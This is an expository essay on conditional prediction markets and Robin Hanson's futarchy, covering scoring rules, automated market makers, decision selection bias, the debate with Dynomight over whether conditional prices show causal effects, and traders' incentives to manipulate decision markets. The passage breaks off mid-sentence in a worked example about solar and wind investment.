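# Conditional prediction markets and futarchy as ways to judge plans before their outcomes are known

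## How a conditional market scores a plan

In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on what will happen if a particular plan is adopted. If the plan goes ahead, the bets pay out according to the result; otherwise, the organiser refunds them. The market price before the decision can then serve as a forecast of how the plan would turn out. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in the 1990s that organisations consult such prices when choosing among options. He later proposed futarchy, a form of government in which such prices would determine which policies are adopted.

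Conditional prediction markets and futarchy both address the delay between a choice and its consequences. A firm that replaces its chief executive, or a government that rebuilds its school system, may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and it never sees what the other option would have brought. Meanwhile it depends on advisers, most of whom lose little by being wrong, whereas in a market they would have to stake money on their forecasts.

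### Two markets and a refund

An ordinary prediction market trades contracts that pay according to a future event. In the 2007 draft of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if the Democratic party wins the 2008 US presidential election. Anyone willing to pay $0.70 for it acts as if the chance of a win were at least 70 percent, and an observer can read a market price of $0.70 as the traders' joint forecast. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) note in *Prediction Markets* that this reading can hold even if some traders are irrational, as long as rational traders make the marginal trades.

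A conditional market refunds all trades if its condition isn't met. Hanson's main example is a company called OldTek, whose board must decide by the end of the quarter whether to dismiss the chief executive. An exchange opens two markets. Trades in the dismissal market stand only if the board dismisses him, and trades in the retention market stand only if it keeps him. Hanson has people trade OldTek shares themselves, but the arithmetic is simpler if each contract instead pays the price of one OldTek share, in cash, a year after the decision. That share price is the outcome measure, the number used to settle the bets.

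Suppose the dismissal contract trades at $60 and the retention contract at $50. Jones, a junior employee, expects the share price to be $66 if his boss is dismissed and $45 if not. He buys 100 dismissal contracts for $6,000, which the exchange holds, and sells 100 retention contracts for $5,000, posting enough collateral to cover what he might owe.

| What happens | Dismissal contracts, bought at $60 | Retention contracts, sold at $50 | Jones's result |
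|---|---|---|---|
| Board dismisses; share later at $68 | Pay $6,800 | Cancelled, money returned | Gains $800 |
| Board dismisses; share later at $55 | Pay $5,500 | Cancelled, money returned | Loses $500 |
| Board keeps him; share later at $46 | Cancelled, money returned | Jones owes $4,600 | Gains $400 |
| Board keeps him; share later at $57 | Cancelled, money returned | Jones owes $5,700 | Loses $700 |

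The refund makes the price a conditional forecast. Let *q* be the chance of a dismissal and *V* the share price Jones expects if the board does dismiss. If he buys a contract at price *x*, his expected profit is *q* × (*V* − *x*), because he gets *x* back otherwise. Whether this profit is positive depends only on whether *x* is below *V*, so Jones should be willing to pay up to $66 even if he thinks a dismissal unlikely.

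The size of the expected profit does depend on *q*. Jones expects to make $3 per contract when *q* is 50%, but only six cents when it is 1%, which hardly justifies researching the plan. Hanson concedes that supporters of unlikely proposals earn little this way, and suggests that they try their ideas on a smaller scale first. Cash also earns nothing while traders wait for a refund. He proposes betting with index fund shares or inflation-indexed bonds instead, so that the stake grows in the meantime.

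The same forecast is available without any cancelled trades. *Policy Markets*, a web page by Hanson from April 1996, suggested splitting a dollar into contracts that each pay in one state of the world: war and Clinton re-elected, war and Clinton not re-elected, and so on. A bank can sell the full set for $1 at no risk, since exactly one of them will pay. If *W* is a measure of welfare scaled to lie between zero and one, and *N* is the adoption of a new policy, the contract "pays *W* dollars if *N*" is worth P(*N*) × E[*W* | *N*], the chance of adoption times the welfare expected given adoption. The contract "pays $1 if *N*" is worth P(*N*). When traders swap one for the other, they settle on the ratio of the two values, in which P(*N*) cancels, leaving E[*W* | *N*]. Hanson cautions that all such readings hold only so far as a dollar is worth the same to traders in every state. If a policy's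 bad outcomes coincide with a general slump, when traders value an extra dollar more, the price will differ from the expected value.

### Paying for improvement

Jones needs someone to trade with, and may not find anyone. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing. No sensible person would bet against the informed one, so the information never enters an ordinary market. Even when several people are informed, one trader's gain is another's loss, and an offer to bet is a reason for suspicion.

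Hanson's remedy builds on an older device for questioning a single forecaster. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting what she believes. The obvious formula fails. Suppose a sponsor pays her the probability that she gave to whatever then happens. If she believes that an event has a 70 percent chance, she does best to report 100 percent, for an expected payment of 0.70 against 0.58 for the truth. The quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, corrects this by charging for overconfidence. In the form that Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use, the score is

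2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities given).

A report of 70 percent scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it does not, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent expects to score 0.58. If she reported 100 percent, she would score 1 or −1 and expect only 0.40. In general, reporting *r* when she believes *p* lowers her expected score by 2(*r* − *p*)², which is zero only when the two are equal. Chen and colleagues call a rule strictly proper when reporting her true belief is the only way to maximize her expected score. A flat fee of $5 is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same for every report and so gives her no reason to think hard.

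When several people answer the same question, the sponsor has several forecasts to reconcile and several people to pay. Hanson's solution is to have them take turns using one scoring rule. Anyone may change a single public forecast, and whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* describe this as "a scoring rule anyone can use at any time", provided that each user pays off the last one. For example, if the forecast opens at 50 percent, a first trader might move it to 60 and a second to 70. If the event happens, the first earns 0.18 and the second 0.14. If it does not, they lose 0.22 and 0.26. Traders cannot alter the score of the forecast they replace, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best for them. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor's total payment depends only on the opening and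 closing forecasts, however many people trade in between.

The guarantee covers only one report at a time. Chen and colleagues point out that a trader who can trade again later may do better by first misleading the others and then profiting from correcting the forecast. The guarantee also requires that the forecast not affect which bets settle, and this condition fails when the market guides a decision.

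### The logarithmic market maker

Most people would sooner buy and sell contracts than file probabilities. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show how to translate between the two. The result is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and will always trade. It keeps count of the contracts it has sold on each of *n* possible outcomes, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, each contract paying $1 if its outcome occurs. For Hanson's logarithmic version of the scoring rule, the total that traders have paid follows the cost function

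C(*q*) = *b* · ln( e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*) ).

A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of contract *i* is e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets, so the prices add up to one. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how far a purchase of a given size moves the price. If a market has two outcomes, *b* is 10,000 and the opening price is $0.50, a trader who buys 5,000 contracts on one outcome pays about $2,809 and raises its price to about $0.62.

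If all *n* outcomes start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most *b* · ln *n*, here about $6,931. If outcome *i* occurs, the sponsor owes *q*ᵢ and has collected C(*q*) minus the opening value of C, which is *b* · ln *n*. Since C(*q*) is never smaller than *q*ᵢ, the loss cannot exceed *b* · ln *n*. Chen and Pennock describe this loss as the cost of gathering information. It also addresses the worry that traders can win only what other traders lose, because they can now win the sponsor's money too.

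A different pricing formula cannot eliminate this expense. Chen and Pennock prove that, among a broad class of market makers with the same maximum loss, none offers deeper trading than another at every price. They also calculate the minimum loss a sponsor must risk to guarantee a given depth. For it to always take about 100 contracts to move a two-outcome price by one cent, the sponsor must risk at least $1,250.

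For the OldTek board, the program would run once per option. With a share-price ceiling of, say, $100, one contract in each market pays the share price divided by 100, and the other pays the rest of the dollar. A price of $0.60 for the first contract is then a forecast of $60. Only one of the two markets settles, so the sponsor pays for only one. The logarithmic rule also suits a single market covering both the dismissal and the share price, because a bet on the share price given a dismissal leaves the forecast chance of a dismissal unchanged. Hanson reports that no other scoring rule has this property for all such bets.

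### From a signal to the board to a form of government

Hanson wrote in *Hail Jeffrey Wernick*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that he started writing about prediction markets in 1988. He told the Cato Institute that he had first worked with people who hoped the coming Web would improve public conversation, but that he began to doubt it would. His April 1996 page *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* made a modest early proposal for conditional markets. Each company's stock would trade in a second market, where trades would be called off unless the chief executive left within a year. If the price there was consistently above the ordinary one, the board would have evidence, hard to dismiss, that traders expected the stock to be worth more if the chief executive left.

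Decision markets are sets of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices people use to choose. Hanson used the term as the title of a 1999 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In a talk to colleagues that October, also called *Decision Markets*, Hanson (1999) paired choices with outcomes that a market could settle on: school vouchers with test scores, health care regulation with lifespan, and the choice of president with war deaths. The first draft of *Shall We Vote on Values*, dated September 2000, extended the idea to all of government and worked through thirty-one design issues. The list had grown to thirty-three by 2007, and the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published the article in 2013.

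In Hanson's proposal, voters and their representatives decide what counts as success, and speculators decide what will bring it about. The legislature would define a measure called GDP+, and agencies would compute it after the fact. His simplest version is the square root of GDP in each period, averaged over the indefinite future at a discount of a few percent a year. Fuller versions add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. To make corruption harder, several agencies could each measure it, with the median as the official figure. Legislators might also cheat, for instance by writing a large bonus into GDP+ for building a favoured road, and Hanson relies on courts and public scandal to stop them.

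The statistician Andrew Gelman asked why one would not simply poll people on their happiness. But he observed in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) that once the survey steers policy, people's answers become political statements. The same problem applies to any outcome measure that the people affected can influence by what they report.

A proposal would become law when the market forecast of GDP+ with the proposal was clearly higher than the forecast without it. In Hanson's example, the gap between the prices might have to be at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. A proposer might pay a $100,000 fee and get back ten times that amount if the proposal succeeded. A second market could veto the proposal by forecasting harm to welfare as the legislature will define it a year later. The veto guards against mistakes in the current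 definition, because a trader who spots a loophole can bet that the legislature will close it. Hanson wants the founding rules to be strict, since speculators can use them to approve looser ones.

In the 2000 draft, Hanson complains that the experts on committees and in advisory agencies declare their advice and face no clear penalty for error, and that the experts who chose them had no better incentives. In a speculative market, he argues in *Futarchy*, people who know they are ignorant stay out, and those who don't know it lose their money and leave. He cites evidence that orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, that markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight, and that election markets came closer to the result than major polls did 451 times out of 596. Gelman thought the last comparison a little misleading, because a poll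 measures opinion at the time and isn't meant as a forecast.

The list has a more serious limitation for judging plans, because its outcomes all arrive within months at most and none of the forecasts was conditional on a decision. Hanson says that no study had directly compared market estimates with those of academic-style institutions, which he wants markets to displace. He also says that long-term movements in aggregate prices may be an exception to market efficiency, since risk and delay discourage speculators from correcting errors there. The same problem could affect GDP+, which is a long-term aggregate. Hanson presents his proposal as engineering, where a concept with a five percent chance of working deserves a prototype if success would repay the cost thirty times over. His evidence is enough to justify trials by that standard.

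### Advice and command

The 1996 market for chief executives was advisory, so the board would see the price and do as it liked. In an interview in Hanania's *Futarchy*, Hanson described the gap between the two prices as an estimate of what the chief executive is worth to the company, which directors could weigh with whatever else they know. In 2014 he told Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, that with enough money he would create such markets for the Fortune 500 companies. He also suggested that an aid organisation compare projects by their forecast effect on mortality. Hahn and Tetlock (2006) discussed futarchy alongside more modest ideas, including Michael Abramowicz's plan to use market forecasts to improve cost-benefit analysis.

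In a binding market, a decision rule turns prices into a choice, so the board no longer decides. OldTek's charter might set a cautious rule that requires a dismissal if the highest offer to buy in the dismissal market stayed above the lowest offer to sell in the retention market for 90 percent of the quarter's last week. The simplest alternative, the highest-price rule, always adopts the option with the best forecast, however small its lead. Hanson gives an intermediate example for a central bank. Each week, three markets would forecast economic performance given a rise, a cut or no change in interest rates. The bank would change rates only if the price in the market for a rise or a cut was consistently higher than the price in the market for no change.

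Hanson proposes a cautious start with small corporate trials, but he sees a technical flaw in advisory markets that binding ones avoid. If directors know things that traders do not, a chief executive's dismissal is itself news about the company, and the conditional price will include that news. This causes decision selection bias. To prevent it, Hanson would either let the insiders trade or let the prices decide, with a clear decision date in both cases. Binding markets create a different problem, because a chief executive who could have ignored an unwelcome advisory price now has to move the price to keep his job. Hanson would make him trade under his own name.

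### What a usable score requires

Suppose the OldTek board finds the dismissal contract trading $10 above the other. That gap is worth acting on only if dismissing the chief executive would add roughly $10 to the share price. A forecast can be accurate about companies that dismiss their chief executives and still be a poor guide to whether this one should, so the gap has to reflect the effect of the dismissal and exclude whatever else the decision would reveal.

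The market also has to resist distortion by two kinds of traders. Interested traders, like the chief executive, gain or lose from the decision itself and may pay to move the price. Neutral traders want only a trading profit, but when the price determines which bets stand, they too may earn more by distorting it than by trading on their true estimates.

The market also has to produce a price for the date that matters. Jones left $6,000 with the exchange for a year. The outcome measure in Hanson's central bank example runs for forty quarters, and GDP+ has no final date. A plan whose consequences take ten years to appear needs traders who will study it now and wait that long to be paid, or an earlier event that can settle their bets without changing the question.

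## Whether the price shows what a plan would cause

Traders in OldTek's dismissal market forecast the share price *given that* the board dismisses the chief executive, but the board needs to know what price the dismissal would *cause*. If *V* is the share price a year later, statisticians write the first as E[*V* | dismiss] and the second as E[*V* | do(dismiss)], where "do" stands for an intervention from outside that changes nothing else. The two can differ if the board's choice reveals something traders didn't know, whether the board knows it already or learns it before deciding.

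Suppose the directors have seen early sales figures for a new product and will make the right choice whether sales are good or poor. Traders know everything in the table below except the sales figures, and they think good and poor sales are equally likely.

| | Share price under a new chief executive | Share price under the present one | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales are poor | $60 | $50 | Dismiss |
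| Sales are good | $65 | $70 | Keep |
| Average of the two cases | $62.50 | $60 | |
| Price in the conditional market | $60 | $70 | |

As far as traders can tell, a dismissal would add $2.50 to the share price. But the dismissal contract settles only if sales are poor, so it trades at $60, while the retention contract trades at $70. An outsider comparing these prices would conclude that a dismissal would lower the share price by $10. No trader has made a mistake, and none could expect to profit by moving either price.

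Hanson called this decision selection bias in slides from 2002. His Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias* plots a company's value if it dismisses its chief executive against its value if it keeps him. Speculators know only that the true point lies inside an oval, while the board knows exactly where it is. In one example, the speculators' best guess favours dismissal but the prices favour keeping him. Hanson says he designed this example as a worst case, and he draws many other ovals to show that the problem is rare. But the companies are hypothetical, so we can't infer from them how often a real board's situation resembles the worst case. Even a bias too small to reverse the ranking would misstate how much a dismissal is worth.

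### How the objection developed

The case against futarchy on these grounds developed mostly on blogs. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagined American voters choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while Kim Jong-un threatens a nuclear attack and a rebellion threatens Kim. The example has seven equally likely states of the world, and in each one the choice of president has no effect on whether the attack happens.

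| | States in which Clinton wins | States in which Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim survives and attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Kim survives and does not attack | 1 | 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim, no attack | 1 | 2 |

If someone could install either candidate, the chance of an attack would be two in seven with either one. But an attack comes in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins. The conditional price of an attack would therefore be 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, and voters who relied on these prices would choose Bush for no good reason. A Clinton victory is evidence that Kim survived, because he survives in two thirds of Clinton's states and only half of Bush's.

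This example depends on the order of events. Anders_H explained that people trade first, then the confounding event happens, and then the decision is made. Anyone who bets before the rebellion has succeeded or failed must allow for what the election result will reveal about it. This happens even without inside information, since every trader knows the table and agrees that the president makes no difference.

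One fix is to run separate markets for each candidate with Kim in power and with Kim gone, then weight the results by the chance of each. For Clinton, that gives 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7, which is the correct figure. But the number of markets doubles with every further yes-or-no factor. Ten such factors would require 1,024 markets per candidate, nearly all ending in refunds, and people would still argue about which factors to include. Anders_H had more faith in a second fix, in which the governing body commits to choosing the president only by the market prices. Kim's fate could then affect the election only through those prices.

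In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld put the objection in philosophical terms, arguing that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should prefer the option it would most like to learn it was going to choose. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) describes. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. A causal theorist takes both boxes because the money is already either there or not. An evidential theorist takes only the closed box, and agents who do so almost always leave with $1 million, according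 to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023).

Traders in a conditional market would price the player's choice as an evidential theorist does. A contract on her winnings would trade near $1 million conditional on her taking one box and near $1,000 conditional on her taking both, and both prices would prove accurate. Traders can be paid only for results that follow choices people actually make. In a related result, Oesterheld (2018) showed in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that an agent who learns to repeat what has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory.

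Some philosophers defend evidential decision theory, so calling futarchy evidential doesn't refute it. However, OldTek's prices would mislead an evidential theorist on the board too. The evidential calculation in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses both what the decision maker has observed and what she decides. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where the player can see what is in both boxes, she learns nothing more about their contents from her choice. Directors who have read the sales figures likewise learn nothing about sales by dismissing the chief executive, but traders who haven't read them would, and the prices reflect that.

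The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), compared conditional prices to observational studies in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer and thinner. In one play-money market that year, traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the implied chance if it didn't was 5.4 percent. Fear of escalation may well explain most of that difference. But a declaration would also have suggested that NATO's leaders were bolder than people had thought, and so more likely to take other risks.

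Setting the decision date before the outcome date solves only part of the problem. If traders bet on a company's share price in two years, given that its chief executive is dismissed next month, the later price can't have caused the dismissal. But suppose a billionaire has just bought the company and is rumoured to hate the chief executive enough to ruin the firm out of spite. A dismissal would confirm the rumour, so, as Dynomight points out, the dismissal contract could be cheap even if everyone agreed that the chief executive was terrible.

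### The two coins

Dynomight also gave a reason to doubt that letting the prices decide would help. Suppose a blogger will read a banned commenter's appeal only if traders put the chance of reinstatement above 25 percent. The price is 30 percent, and one trader thinks it should be 20 percent. If she is right, other traders will probably come to agree, the price will fall below the threshold, and she will get a refund instead of a profit. If she is wrong, her bet will probably stand and lose. People who think the price is too high therefore don't bet, which pushes it up.

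In June 2025 Dynomight reduced the problem to coins. A trader guesses that a bent coin has a 40 percent chance of landing heads, and someone offers her a contract that pays $1 if it does. Before the flip, the seller will measure the coin's true chance of heads, *b*. He will flip it only if *b* is above one half, and will otherwise return her money. If she pays 50 cents, she can expect to end up with

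E[max(*b*, 0.5)] = 0.5 + E[max(*b* − 0.5, 0)],

because she holds a contract worth *b* dollars if the flip goes ahead and has her 50 cents if it doesn't. If *b* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, this comes to 55 cents. Fifty cents is therefore a good price for a coin she expects to land heads only 40 percent of the time. The formula applies only to a price of 50 cents, as one reader noticed, since a refund returns whatever the buyer paid. Her break-even price is the average of *b* over the cases in which the flip goes ahead, here 60 cents.

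A market could replace the measurement, with the flip going ahead only if the final price is above 50 cents. A trader who thinks the others collectively know more than she does can treat their final price as a rough measurement, and should then bid somewhat more than 40 cents.

The two-coin case shows that this may raise some prices more than others, so the best option may not have the highest price. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. On present information, coin A is slightly better. Each coin has its own market. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone in the other market.

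A trader might pay 90 cents for a coin B contract if she expects people to learn, before trading ends, whether the coin always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will climb towards $1, the organiser will flip it, and she will make 10 cents. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A, and she will get her 90 cents back. She expects to gain 0.59 × 10, or 5.9 cents, and cannot lose money. She would also expect a gain, with no risk of loss, at any other price below $1, so coin B trades far above coin A. When users of the forecasting site Manifold opened such a market, the prices moved as Dynomight had predicted.

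The trader doesn't have to be certain that the truth will come out. Let *r* be the chance that it does, and suppose that the organiser otherwise flips coin B blind, which is the worst case for her. Her break-even price is then

0.59 / (1 − 0.41*r*).

This exceeds the 60 cents that coin A is worth as soon as *r* is above about 4 percent, so a small chance of news can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal options. Reversing a wider gap requires a much larger chance. If coin B had only a 40 percent chance of being the all-heads kind, *r* would have to exceed 56 percent before a trader would pay more for it than for coin A.

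A comment on Overcoming Bias quotes a comparison between conditional bets and stock options, which are worth more when the future is more uncertain. A bet on a plan is cancelled if bad news leads to the plan's rejection, but pays in full if the news is good. This raises the price of whichever plan has the most news still to come, and a proposer could exploit that by timing an announcement.

### Why a better payout formula doesn't help

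Proper scoring rules use a payment formula that makes honest forecasts the most profitable. Dynomight offered a theorem that no payment formula can do the same in markets that cancel bets when the price is low. In the theorem, a trader pays *x* for a contract, the final price is *y*, and the outcome is *z*. The organiser may pay any amount *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), except that if *y* is below some fixed threshold *c*, the organiser drops the plan and refunds *x*.

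Take two traders whose beliefs meet these conditions:

- They give the same chance, above zero, to a final price below *c*.
- For final prices of *c* or more, they have the same beliefs about how price and outcome go together.
- They disagree about the average outcome that the plan would have if the price fell below *c*.

Both traders agree about every case in which the outcome affects the payment, so they expect the same payment from any contract and would bid the same, even though they disagree about how good the plan is. For example, both might think that a coin's price has an even chance of ending above the threshold, and that the coin would then land heads 60 percent of the time. If the price doesn't end above the threshold, one trader expects heads 40 percent of the time and the other expects it never. Their overall estimates of the chance of heads are therefore 50 and 30 percent, and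 no payment formula can make their bids reveal those estimates.

The second condition originally required only that the two traders expect the same *average* outcome when the price is high. A reader objected that a payment could depend on more than the average, for instance if it grew with the square of the outcome. Dynomight agreed and strengthened the condition to its present form, which repairs the proof.

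The theorem shows only that a single market with a cut-off can't always elicit a trader's full estimate of a plan. A decision maker might just need the best option to get the highest price. Another reader raised this point, noting that with two coins the cut-off for each market is the price in the other, where the missing beliefs do affect bids. Dynomight replied that the proof still works if the cut-off varies, and that the ranking also fails in the two-coin example. The argument does require that a low price *always* cancel the bets, so it doesn't apply if the decision is sometimes randomised.

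### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson conceded a good deal in his reply, a 2025 Overcoming Bias post titled *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. The post covers two versions of the coin case. In one, the organiser reveals the nature of coin B a day before trading ends. Early prices for coin B are then much too high, but the closing prices are correct. Even if the organiser ends up with the wrong coin one time in ten, the fair early price is about 93 cents.

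Dynomight designed the other version so that the error lasts. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 he settles the markets at once, on a 2 he reveals the truth about coin B, and on any other number he does nothing. He is equally likely to draw a 1 or a 2 first, so *r* is one half and the break-even price for coin B is about 74 cents. The price stays there until he draws one of them. If he draws a 1 first, he flips the worse coin. Hanson agrees that relying on a naive reading of such prices would be a mistake.

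Hanson responds that both versions share an order of events that a well-designed market can avoid, in which traders set a price, then information comes out, and then someone uses it to decide. He argues that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision draws on information that is missing from the prices, and he proposes several ways to prevent that.

Letting insiders trade would work at OldTek. If the directors know that sales are poor and bet accordingly, the prices move to $60 if the chief executive is dismissed and $50 if not, which correctly favours dismissal. The organiser could instead publish what the directors know. If the decision date is clear, people trading just before it don't have to worry about what the board might learn later. Hanson would measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before it, so that news comes out before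 the measurement rather than during it.

If nobody knows when the decision should come, Hanson would make "wait" an option with its own market. In the coin case, there would be separate markets for coin A, coin B and waiting just before each possible decision. If waiting has no downside and the truth about coin B will eventually come out, then waiting leads to a certain win 59 percent of the time and to a flip of coin A otherwise. That is worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, compared with 60 cents for coin A and 59 cents for coin B. Under the highest-price rule, the organiser would correctly wait. A real plan would need new markets at every step, and delay has its own drawbacks, but traders could allow for those in the price of waiting.

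Other defenders of futarchy answered Dynomight by looking at the bid that changes the decision. In the single-coin example, a trader thinks the coin has a 40 percent chance of heads, and it will be flipped only if the price ends above 50 cents. She can safely bid 45 cents, because somebody else would have to push the price above 50, and presumably that person would know something. But if she pushes it from 49 to 51 cents herself, she can't take the flip as a sign that someone knows better. If she raised the price to 51 by accident with five minutes left, she should sell, because the organiser would be about to flip a coin that she believes will probably land tails. On this view, the distortion affects options that are unlikely to win, and it fades as a bid comes close to changing the decision.

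One of these defenders gives the example of a cancer patient for whom amputating the left leg may be the best treatment only if the scans come back a certain way, which has a 1 percent chance. Before the scans, traders can bid up the amputation contract at little risk because they expect a refund in most cases. But none of them will want to push its price above all the others. The prices would then be a poor guide to how good each treatment is, even though the best one would still have the highest price.

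Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she is making the last bid should bid honestly. But if honest bidding is profitable only at the end, people may wait until the last second, and earlier prices would reflect little of what they know. The argument also fails if the truth about the coins can still be revealed after the deciding bid. In the version with the daily draw, a trader who pays 61 cents to put coin B into first place expects to lose 2 cents if settlement comes first. If the revelation comes first, she expects to gain 0.59 × 39, or about 23 cents. If the two are equally likely, she should make the bid even though it puts the worse coin first. The argument that the last bidder should be honest therefore depends on Hanson's condition that no relevant news arrive between the trade and the decision.

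### The bronze bull and the bailout

In all these cases the confusing information comes from outside the market, from a sales report, a rebellion or a trick coin. According to an argument from January 2026, traders can produce the bias themselves, even when the decision depends only on prices. In its example, someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square, ten times as tall as the one on Wall Street. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare. But if traders believe that a country approves such extravagance only when its economy is strong, they will expect the approval contracts to settle in good times and the rejection contracts in bad ones.

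Suppose welfare will be 100 in good times and 80 in bad, with even odds, and the statue subtracts 1 in either case. Approval has a 70 percent chance in good times and a 30 percent chance in bad. Good times are then 70 percent likely given approval, so the approval contract is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 − 1, or 93. The rejection contract is worth 86, so the statue gets built under the highest-price rule. Even a weak link between approval and the economy can be enough. With these numbers, the statue wins if the chance of approval is above 52.5 percent in good times and correspondingly below 47.5 percent in bad.

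A bailout has the opposite problem. Suppose a rescue package would add 3 to welfare in good times or bad, but has a 30 percent chance of approval in good times and a 70 percent chance in bad times. Traders therefore take approval as a sign of crisis. The approval contract is worth 89 and the rejection contract 94, so the package fails even though it would raise welfare.

According to the argument, such a belief can also sustain itself. A trader with private news of a slump can save money by betting in whichever market the slump makes more likely to settle, and her bets reinforce the pattern. The effect is strongest when traders are least sure about the economy, which is also when the country most needs their forecasts.

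The argument is flawed because its mathematical model assumes the 70 percent instead of deriving it from what traders do. If closing prices alone determine the decision, the decision reveals nothing new about the economy to anyone who can see those prices. A trader in the last minute therefore has no reason to expect a better economy if the plan is approved than if it is rejected, unless fresh news may still arrive.

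A shared superstition might still survive, because the losing market never settles. Suppose everything known at the close makes good and bad times equally likely. The approval contract will settle, so traders who overpay for it lose money and its price falls to its true value of 89. The rejection contract is worth 90, but if superstition holds its price at 86, the country approves the statue and anyone who bought the rejection contract only gets a refund. A trader with enough money could buy rejection contracts until their price passed 89. The country would then reject the statue, and she would collect an average of 90 for contracts that cost her less. Small traders can't profit this way if they can't move the price that far and can't count on others to help. So the bull gets approved only if there is late news or each trader is too small to change the decision.

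Under Hanson's two-week averaging rule, economic news in the second week can decide whether a proposal is adopted after people have already traded on it in the first. The short measuring period that Hanson recommends elsewhere would reduce this bias.

### What each side has to assume

Hanson's defence works if, by the time anyone relies on the prices, they reflect everything that will influence the choice. This is plausible for a binding market with a fixed closing time and insiders who trade freely. It is much less plausible for advisory markets, where directors may withhold what they know and decide when they like. The critics have to assume that relevant news can arrive after people trade, or that beliefs about what a choice signals can persist despite traders' efforts to profit from correcting them. They have shown that prices can mislead under these conditions, but not that prices usually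 do.

Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people are as sceptical of them as of other observational statistics. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which designers must guard against but which is no reason to give up on elections. It argues that the coin case is artificial, partly because everyone knows the exact odds and the answer comes out before trading ends. The exact odds matter little, since a trader with only a rough idea of coin B's odds would reason the same way. It is also normal for news to arrive before a decision. A government considering a ten-year plan may see a feasibility study, a pilot result and a change of minister between the first trade and the final vote.

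Advocates still tend to overlook the distinction. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) discusses a day in July when a scandal raised the market chance that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, would drop out from 9 to 96 percent. The Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54 to 63 percent. Dividing this 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the probability of his withdrawal, gives a gain of about 10 points from his leaving, if the scandal affected the party's chances only by making him more likely to leave. The post describes this as an assumption and argues that conditional contracts would give cleaner estimates of "exactly what a decision maker needs". Such contracts would remove the need for the division, but the price given his withdrawal would still include whatever traders thought his leaving revealed about the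 race. Platner was free to ignore the prices, and a candidate may be more likely to quit when he has seen bad private polls or knows that more revelations are coming.

Dynomight has asked for a full set of conditions under which traders with different beliefs will arrive at the causal estimate, but nobody in the exchange has stated one. Hanson answers that prices converge on whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that a decision maker should use that same estimate. He doubts that theory can go much further, because human behaviour is so complicated, and hopes to run laboratory experiments to find robust decision rules. His main remedy depends on insiders who are allowed to trade actually trading on what they know, even though their bids help determine which contracts are cancelled.

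## Why a trader who wants only profit may mislead the decision maker

Suppose OldTek lets its directors trade and uses the closing prices to decide whether to keep its chief executive. One director correctly estimates the share price under either decision and cares only about her trading profit. She may gain most from the worse decision, because the exchange refunds all trades in the market for the rejected option, so she can't profit from what she knows about that option. If the dismissal price is badly wrong and the retention price is right, she can profit only if the company dismisses him.

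According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, traders with no stake in the decision have an incentive to mislead the decision maker only if the organiser cancels some of the markets and the prices help determine which ones. OldTek's board could remove the incentive by ignoring the prices, but its choice would then depend on whatever else the directors know, which brings back decision selection bias.

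### A false report about wind power

Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. One market forecasts the chance of a profit from solar, another the chance of a profit from wind, and the company picks the option with the higher forecast. Before the last trade, the forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees with the wind forecast but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance.

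| Her report | Solar | Wind | Company invests in | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 0 |
| False | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 2/9 |

The organiser pays her by the quadratic rule for improving on the previous forecast. If she believes the chance is *q* and changes the forecast from *p* to *r*, she expects to earn

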